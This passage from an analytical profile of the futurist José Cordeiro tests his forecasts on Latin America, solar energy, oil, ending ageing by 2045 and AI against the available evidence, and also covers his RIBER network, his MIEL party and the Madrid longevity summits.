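The success scenario includes several dated events, and some of them are wrong. North and South Korea did not reunify in 2020, nobody signed a peace treaty in Jerusalem in 2022, and the World Expo of 2030 will be in Riyadh rather than Mexico City. The scenario's description of Chile is harder to judge, because the World Bank has classed the country as high-income for more than a decade, but Chile is still much poorer than most of western Europe. Cordeiro's figure of more than 70 million Hispanic people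 in the United States by 2030 looks right, as there were already about 68 million in 2024.

Cordeiro was describing a future he hoped for, and the events in his scenario can fairly be defended as illustrations. The study's own participants had doubted much of what it describes. The scenario combines at least five of their "surprises": political union (47.7%), a single currency (45.0%), the return of emigrant talent (45.9%), a reputation for quality goods (37.5%) and the end of most armies (23.9%). If the five were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be less than 1%. They are not independent, since a political union would make a single currency more likely, for example, but the chance of all five still cannot be higher than 23.9%, the figure for the least likely one.

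Bobak calls Cordeiro the study's principal author in *Latinoamerica 2030*, a report on a discussion at the Inter-American Dialogue in Washington in April 2013. Cordeiro told the meeting that the best scenario depended on using technology efficiently. Peter Hakim, the Dialogue's former president, replied that what mattered was making the right decisions about technology, and he doubted that growth would benefit every country. Much the same objection appears in the study's second scenario. The Mexican and Bolivian nodes later produced a successor study looking ahead to 2050, and The Millennium Project reports that the Bolivian node presented it to Paraguay's president in June 2024.

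### RIBER

The Latin American nodes had worked together on the 2030 study, and in 2014 they and the Spanish node began to form a permanent network, the Red Iberoamericana de Prospectiva (RIBER). They formally established it in February 2015 in Santo Domingo, at former Dominican president Leonel Fernández's foundation. Guillermo Gándara, a Mexican futurist, told Torres (2024) that the network grew from personal invitations Cordeiro had sent to colleagues across the region. Gándara received one himself, so his account is good evidence that Cordeiro was the founder in practice as well as in title.

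RIBER joins 15 nodes, and Cordeiro led it for its first decade. Its first large project was the 2016 survey, in which 35 authors described the history and prospects of futures studies in 14 countries. The Venezuelan chapter describes a weak field, with 43 Venezuelan studies between 1970 and 2000, many of which decision-makers did not use. A search of international research databases from 1982 onward found no Venezuelan publications on the subject. Cordeiro's profile at The Millennium Project calls him "probably the leading futurist from Venezuela", which may well be true, though the country had few other prominent futurists.

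He handed the presidency to Gándara at a meeting in Monterrey at the end of September 2024. Gándara also became executive director, and the new board included another Venezuelan, Karelys Abarca. According to Torres, the new leaders wanted to open up the network's membership and attract younger people to the field.

### Singularity University

The post that appears most often in Cordeiro's publicity is at Singularity University. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who popularised the idea of the singularity, and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis opened it in 2009 at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. It was not an accredited university and awarded no degrees. About 40 students attended the first summer programme, which lasted nine weeks and covered subjects such as artificial intelligence, biotechnology and energy. Shorter courses for executives followed. In 2012 it began converting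 from a non-profit into a company, and it now sells training and events under the name Singularity.

WorldCity's short biography, *Jose Cordeiro*, gives the most precise account of Cordeiro's role, listing him as the university's energy adviser from 2009 to 2012. Two other sources confirm his connection with the university. Danaylov's podcast interview, *Jose Cordeiro* (2012), introduces him as a member of the faculty. Cordeiro (2013), published in a Russian journal, lists him as the university's energy consultant and gives an email address on its domain.

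The job was probably part-time, because his slides from June 2012 also list three years at the Institute of Developing Economies in Japan, which would cover the same period. "Founding faculty" is a fair description if he taught in the first year, and he still signed the RIBER book as a "founding professor" in 2016. But Kurzweil and Diamandis founded the university, so Thinking Heads is wrong to count Cordeiro among the founders.

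### Energularity

Cordeiro's subject there was energy. His term "energularity", from "energy" and "singularity", means a rapid shift from fossil fuels to solar power and other sources so plentiful that energy becomes almost free. In *The “Energularity”*, an essay for the Lifeboat Foundation, he describes history as a series of energy "waves" in which people burned wood, then coal, oil and gas, and will move on to hydrogen, solar and nuclear power.

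He calls this process "decarbonization" and "hydrogenization", and it has a basis in chemistry. Coal has roughly one hydrogen atom or fewer per carbon atom, oil has about two, and methane, the main component of natural gas, has four. Burning hydrogen releases energy without producing carbon dioxide, so a fuel with more hydrogen emits less carbon dioxide for the same heat. Natural gas emits a little over half as much as coal. Pure hydrogen would be the last step, and solar power could be used to make it.

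Cordeiro's argument ends with a worldwide energy network, the "Enernet", modelled on the internet. The sun is always shining somewhere, so a global grid could carry power from the day side of the planet to the night side. Cordeiro expects people to use more energy as a result, and he welcomes this. The Club of Rome's report had warned of limits, but Cordeiro (2013) argues in *Energy Singularity: From Scarcity to Abundance* that more plentiful renewable sources are the only way to avoid a future energy crisis.

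Cordeiro was right about the direction of solar power, and did better on this point than many official forecasters, who expected much slower growth. Solar supplied less than half a percent of the world's electricity in 2012 and about 7% in 2024, while the price of panels fell by around 90%.

Energy use has not followed the waves he describes, though. New fuels have mostly added to the old ones, and in 2024 the world burned more coal than ever. According to Lampadia, a Peruvian website, he said in Lima in the 2010s that fossil fuels made up 80% of the energy industry, a share that has barely changed since.

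His forecast for oil was more specific. In their 2016 chapter, he and Blanco endorsed a prediction by the former Saudi oil minister Ahmed Zaki Yamani that the oil age would end in 2030, and added that prices had entered a "terminal" decline. Oil averaged about $44 a barrel that year, about $100 in 2022 and about $80 in 2024, when the world used a record of more than 100 million barrels a day.

Solar power also cannot replace oil by 2030 at anything like its present rate of growth. Its share of electricity has been doubling about every three years, which would take it from 7% in 2024 to 28% in 2030. But electricity is only about a fifth of the energy that people and businesses use, so solar would then supply around 6% of the total. Its real contribution would be somewhat larger, because electric motors waste much less energy than petrol engines, but most cars, ships and aircraft would still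 run on oil.

The idea of free energy has a different problem: customers still have to pay, through their bills, for the panels, the land, the cables and the batteries that keep the lights on at night. This is true even when the power itself is free. Sunlight costs nothing, so a solar farm spends almost nothing on producing one more unit of power, and on sunny days wholesale prices in some countries already fall to zero or below. A global grid would add a great deal to the cost and require countries to trust one another with their electricity supply.

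Blanco and Cordeiro ended their chapter by asking what Venezuela's oil reserves, the largest in the world, would be worth once oil was obsolete. Venezuela's production fell from more than two million barrels a day in 2016 to under one million in 2024, but the world was still buying oil, and the fall was due to mismanagement, lack of investment and American sanctions.

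## What has he predicted and campaigned for from Spain?

After moving to Madrid, Cordeiro devoted most of his public work to ending death from ageing. In 2023 the academic publisher Springer released *The Death of Death*, an English edition of *La muerte de la muerte*, which he wrote with David Wood. According to its subtitle, the book covers both the scientific possibility of physical immortality and its moral defence. Wood, who organises the discussion group London Futurists, first met Cordeiro in 2006 at a TransVision conference in Helsinki.

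The authors use "immortality" to mean a life that ageing does not end. People could still die in accidents or choose to die, which is why Cordeiro calls death "optional" rather than impossible. A healthy young adult in a rich country has roughly a one in 2,000 chance of dying in a given year. If everybody kept that risk for life, half would die within about 1,400 years.

### The argument of *The Death of Death*

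Cordeiro and Wood start by classing ageing as a disease. In 2019 Cordeiro predicted that medicine would soon cure basically all diseases, "including ageing, which we consider a disease", as Gómez reported in *Más de 6.000 españoles votaron para vencer a la muerte*. The usual objection is that a disease is a departure from normal health, whereas everyone who lives long enough ages. The World Health Organization also dropped a planned entry for "old age" from its latest classification of diseases after critics warned that doctors would use it to write off elderly patients. Cordeiro argues that the label would bring in money, because governments and companies pay for research on diseases. That is a fair point about funding, though the label would not itself make ageing easier to treat.

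The authors then discuss living things that seem to escape ageing. The International Longevity Alliance's *Madrid Declaration for Longevity*, a one-page text from 2023, follows the same reasoning and lists germ cells, cancer cells and some hydras and jellyfish as examples. The argument is that if some living things can escape ageing, no law of biology forbids it.

But a hydra is a tiny freshwater animal that stays young by constantly replacing its cells. People could not replace their brain cells so freely without risking their memories. Cancer cells are an even less encouraging model, because the unlimited multiplication that lets them escape ageing is also what makes them deadly.

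Cordeiro replies that such creatures only have to show that it is possible, and that scientists can already make old cells young. The Japanese biologist Shinya Yamanaka found that switching on four genes returns an adult cell to a state like that of an embryo. Doing this fully inside a living body is dangerous. When a team at the CNIO, Spain's national cancer research centre in Madrid, did it in mice in 2013, the animals grew tumours. Researchers now try to stop the process partway, so that a cell becomes younger but stays the same type of cell. David Sinclair's laboratory at Harvard restored some vision in mice this way in 2020, and in January 2026 American regulators cleared a first human trial by Life Biosciences, a company he co-founded. The trial will treat damaged optic nerves, mainly to test whether the method is safe.

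Cordeiro and Wood also argue that medicine is becoming an information technology and will therefore improve exponentially, as computers have. Their best example is the cost of reading a human genome, which fell from about $100 million in 2001 to under $1,000. But the analyst Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. Researchers can learn a great deal about the body from cheap genome sequencing, but they still have to find a drug that works and wait to see how it affects patients.

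Cordeiro replies that exponential change looks slow until shortly before it becomes overwhelming. This is true of some technologies, but no disappointing result could count against his reply, because he can attribute any slow year to the early part of the curve.

Even if all of this is true and ageing is curable in principle, a cure could still take twenty years or three hundred.

### What 2030 would require

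Cordeiro expects the world to reach longevity escape velocity by 2030, when medicine would start to add more than a year of remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. He expects doctors to be able to reverse ageing by 2045, making death optional. Both dates follow Ray Kurzweil, who puts the technological singularity in 2045. For people who die too soon, the book offers a "plan B", cryopreservation, in which a company stores the body at very low temperature in the hope that future doctors can revive it. Nobody has yet revived a person stored this way.

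The 2030 forecast is easier to check. Life expectancy at 65 in Spain rose by about three years between 2003 and 2023, or 0.15 years per year. Escape velocity requires a gain of at least one year per year, nearly seven times as much. To reach that in the four years to 2030, the annual gain would have to grow by about 60% every year.

Death rates support the same conclusion. An adult's risk of dying rises by about 9% a year, doubling about every eight years. To keep that risk from rising as people age, the death rate at every age would have to fall by about 8% a year indefinitely. In the richest countries it has been falling by about 2% a year or less.

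There is no sign so far of a group of rich, careful old people who have stopped dying at the usual rates. Such a group should appear soon if the first people to reach escape velocity are those with the best doctors, as Cordeiro could argue in objecting to the use of averages. The French woman Jeanne Calment died in 1997 aged 122, and nobody has broken her record since. The timing also counts against his prediction, because a new drug usually takes about ten years to go from the laboratory to the pharmacy. Whatever is going to transform old age by 2030 ought to be in late-stage trials now.

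S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues (2024) found that gains in life expectancy have slowed overall. Their *Nature Aging* study, *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, examined deaths between 1990 and 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, including Spain. Life expectancy at birth in the longest-lived populations rose by about six and a half years over the period. The researchers concluded that no more than 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100.

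The slowdown has happened partly because most people in rich countries now die old, so each medical success adds fewer years than it used to. Saving a baby from an infection adds eighty years to a life, while saving a 90-year-old from a heart attack adds perhaps four, because something else will soon go wrong.

Cordeiro's best answer to the demographers would be that if curing one disease after another brings so little, medicine should treat the ageing that lies behind them all. Olshansky and colleagues leave room for that, since they call radical life extension implausible unless someone finds a way to slow biological ageing markedly. Their figures rule out reaching escape velocity on present trends. Reaching it would take a new kind of medicine, which Cordeiro predicts will arrive almost at once.

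Later work is consistent with Olshansky's. José Andrade and colleagues (2025) forecast that no generation born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries would live to 100 on average. In his 2025 book *Super Agers*, the American cardiologist Eric Topol argued for delaying heart disease, cancer and dementia, and was sceptical of companies that promise to reverse ageing. Even optimists tend to expect slower progress than Cordeiro does. The biologist Steven Austad has a long-standing bet with Olshansky that someone will have lived to 150 by the year 2150.

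In Cordeiro's favour, he has not moved his date for the end of ageing. In 2017 he spoke of thirty years, in 2019 of twenty-five, and in 2025 still of 2045. Anybody can check that date, whereas many forecasters keep a breakthrough permanently two decades away. In *Madrid Against the Clock*, an article promoting his conference, he allowed that the end of ageing "may not happen overnight".

### What he expects of artificial intelligence

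Artificial intelligence is supposed to make these dates possible. Cordeiro shares Kurzweil's forecast that machines will match human intelligence by 2029 and vastly exceed it by 2045. Such machines could read all of medical research, compare millions of patients and propose treatments that no human team would think of. This could considerably shorten the search for drugs. It would do less to shorten trials, because showing that a treatment makes people live longer means waiting to see how long they live. Researchers hope to avoid this wait by using biomarkers, measurements such as chemical marks on DNA that show how fast a body is ageing, but they first have to show that a drug that improves the marker also prolongs life.

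Cordeiro also expects people to change themselves. Wood reproduced the summary of Cordeiro's 2006 Helsinki talk in *Supporting the SomosMiel revolution* (2019), on his blog dw2. The summary calls evolution by natural selection too slow and proposes "technical selection with engineering design" in its place. Humanity would lose its "monopoly as the only advanced sentient life form on the planet". Cordeiro wrote that posthumans would supplement human beings, not that they would replace them, and acknowledged that redesigning people would raise "crucial questions about our identities and moral status".

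His slogan about the dangers of AI is "I'm not afraid of artificial intelligence, I'm afraid of human stupidity," which his political party used as the title of an article on its website. The slogan covers the misuse of a powerful tool by foolish or malicious people. It leaves out another danger that worries many AI researchers, which is that a system made by intelligent, well-meaning people might pursue a goal they never intended.

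People close to him treat the problem as more serious than the slogan implies. Wood wrote *The Singularity Principles* (2022), a book on how to keep such technologies under control. The Millennium Project has spent several years studying how governments could regulate AI that matches human abilities, and its director, Jerome Glenn, has pressed the United Nations to act.

### A party for Latin Americans, and a friend in Buenos Aires

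In 2019 Cordeiro founded the Movimiento Independiente Euro Latino (MIEL) and headed its list for the European Parliament election in May. When asked whether he was on the left or the right, he would answer that he was from the future. Most of the party's programme was practical. According to Worldcrunch, it had proposals on visas, family migration, the money migrants send home and the recognition of foreign degrees, and the party's candidates came from Spain and at least seven Latin American countries.

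The party also wanted a European agency against ageing, which Gómez reports would have been based in the Canary Islands. Wood wrote on dw2 that it would promote research into ageing as a way of treating dementia, cancer and heart failure together. He estimated that more than 100,000 people die of age-related diseases every day, argued that each day's delay therefore mattered, and asked readers to donate towards social media advertisements. Cordeiro could not have created the agency himself, because only the European Commission can normally propose EU laws and he would have been one of 751 MEPs. But a seat would have given him a public platform, which he is good at using.

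Wood thought Cordeiro had "a fighting chance". Cordeiro's friend Leopoldo López Gil, the father of the Venezuelan opposition leader Leopoldo López, was standing for the conservative People's Party. He told Rodríguez, in *Los 2 venezolanos que son amigos pero rivales*, that his own route was "a bit more realistic". Cordeiro had taught the younger López in Caracas, and the two candidates sometimes met at a Madrid club to discuss Venezuela's currency and the end of death. López Gil was twelfth on his party's list and took the last of its twelve seats.

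The *Resolución de 29 de abril de 2019*, the official notice from the Junta Electoral Central (central electoral board), had admitted 32 lists to the election. MIEL came second to last, with 0.03% of the vote. Gómez gives its total as both 6,971 and 6,791, and 6,719 appears elsewhere, apparently because digits were transposed. The difference hardly matters, because even a list with 296,491 votes won no seat.

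Gómez treated the result as a count of Spaniards who believed that death could be beaten, but it is at least as likely that many of these voters wanted easier visas for their relatives. Around half a million Venezuelans lived in Spain at the time, though not all could vote, and Cordeiro was one of the few candidates who spoke to them directly.

He has since found a much more powerful ally in Javier Milei, the president of Argentina. Briefly's *Milei's immortalist' guru seeks followers in Spain*, a digest of a profile in the newspaper *El País*, describes Cordeiro applauding in a Buenos Aires auditorium on 16 August 2025 as Milei accepted an award from Liberty International, a libertarian organisation. In his speech, Milei praised his friend and quoted his belief that humans will overcome death. The remark was a small part of the occasion. La Nación's *En un evento liberal, Javier Milei recibió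 un premio* confirms the speech and the award but does not mention Cordeiro. It focuses on Milei's attacks on his left-wing opponents and on social justice, which he called robbery.

It is less clear how far Milei shares the belief. Cordeiro told an interviewer earlier that year that Milei "is an immortalist" and expected a cure for ageing soon. Briefly says in its summary that Milei calls himself an immortalist, but in the passage it quotes from *El País*, the word is Cordeiro's.

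Cordeiro and Milei are both free-market economists by conviction, and Milei won the presidency in 2023 after promising to dollarize Argentina, which he has not done. They should disagree about research. Cordeiro's party asked for a new public agency to speed up work on ageing, and Wood wanted politics to "unleash vast public resources" for it. Milei's government has cut spending on public science severely. If public money brings the cure closer, as MIEL argued, such cuts delay it.

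### Madrid as a capital of longevity

Cordeiro has had more success as an organiser than as a candidate. He brought TransVision to Madrid in 2021. On 1 October 2023 the International Longevity Alliance, a network of campaign groups where he is a director, presented the Madrid Declaration. It calls for more research on "the radical extension of life" and expresses hope for "the death of death". The declaration has no named author, but the second phrase is the title of his book.

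The declaration goes further than the evidence in places. It says that Sinclair has rejuvenated organs at Harvard but omits that the organs were the eyes of mice. It then says that the question is "no longer if rejuvenation is possible, but when". It closes with four quotations from well-known figures, which do not all support it equally. Juan Carlos Izpisúa Belmonte, a Spanish biologist at the company Altos Labs, predicts that people will be able to prevent ageing within two decades. María Blasco, then the head of the CNIO, says only that degenerative diseases will remain incurable until medicine controls what causes ageing, and many scientists who don't expect medicine to defeat death would agree with her.

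The International Longevity Summit, which Cordeiro founded, first met in Madrid in 2024. The second edition took place at the city's medical college in October 2025 and still used the web address TransVisionMadrid.com. The organisers expected more than 500 people, according to *Madrid Set to Become the Longevity Capital of Europe*, and planned prizes and a march through the city centre. They announced speakers including the Harvard geneticist George Church and Steve Horvath, who developed a widely used method for estimating a body's age from its DNA. The mayor, José Luis Martínez-Almeida, has helped open the event.

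On 30 September and 1 October 2026 the summit moved to the Royal National Academy of Medicine, founded in 1734. The promotional text *From World Cup Champions to Longevity Champions* (2026) calls this "a major institutional step forward", but the Alliance organised the summit and the academy provided the venue. Neither hosting the summit nor speaking at it commits anyone to its founder's forecasts. Topol and Austad were among the speakers announced for 2026.

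Cordeiro likes to present Madrid as proof of progress because its region has the highest life expectancy in the European Union. The publicity gave the figure as 86.1 years in 2025 and 85.7 in 2026. Small drops like this are common and may only reflect a different year or a revision of the data. But escape velocity would require life expectancy to rise by about a year every year, and even in Madrid it changes by tenths of a year and sometimes falls.

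On the summit's opening day, the newspaper elDiario.es published *La longevidad como nuevo nicho de mercado* (Martínez, 2026), which presented the summit's promises alongside the views of anthropologists and *gerocultoras*, the care assistants, mostly women, who wash, feed and lift people in old-age homes. They called the longevity business "another line of the capitalism of privilege". In 2019, Cordeiro predicted that it would probably be the world's largest industry within ten years.

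There are good reasons for the charge of privilege. Rich people already live longer than poor people. In 2016 the economist Raj Chetty and colleagues found that the richest 1% of men in the United States live almost fifteen years longer than the poorest 1%. A treatment that stopped ageing would widen that gap without limit if only the rich could buy it. There is also the question of what to pay for first. Someone who is 85 today and needs help getting out of bed will gain nothing from a cure in 2045, but would benefit at once from a care home with enough staff.

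Cordeiro answers that new technologies start out expensive and bad and end up cheap and good, as mobile phones did. He adds that a population that stayed healthy would cost the state far less in pensions and hospital care, so governments would have every reason to give everyone the treatment. The saving could be very large if the treatment works as he hopes. However, medicine does not always get cheaper as phones have. Pills often become cheap once their patents expire, but several recent gene therapies, which are closer to what he has in mind, cost more than two million dollars per patient.
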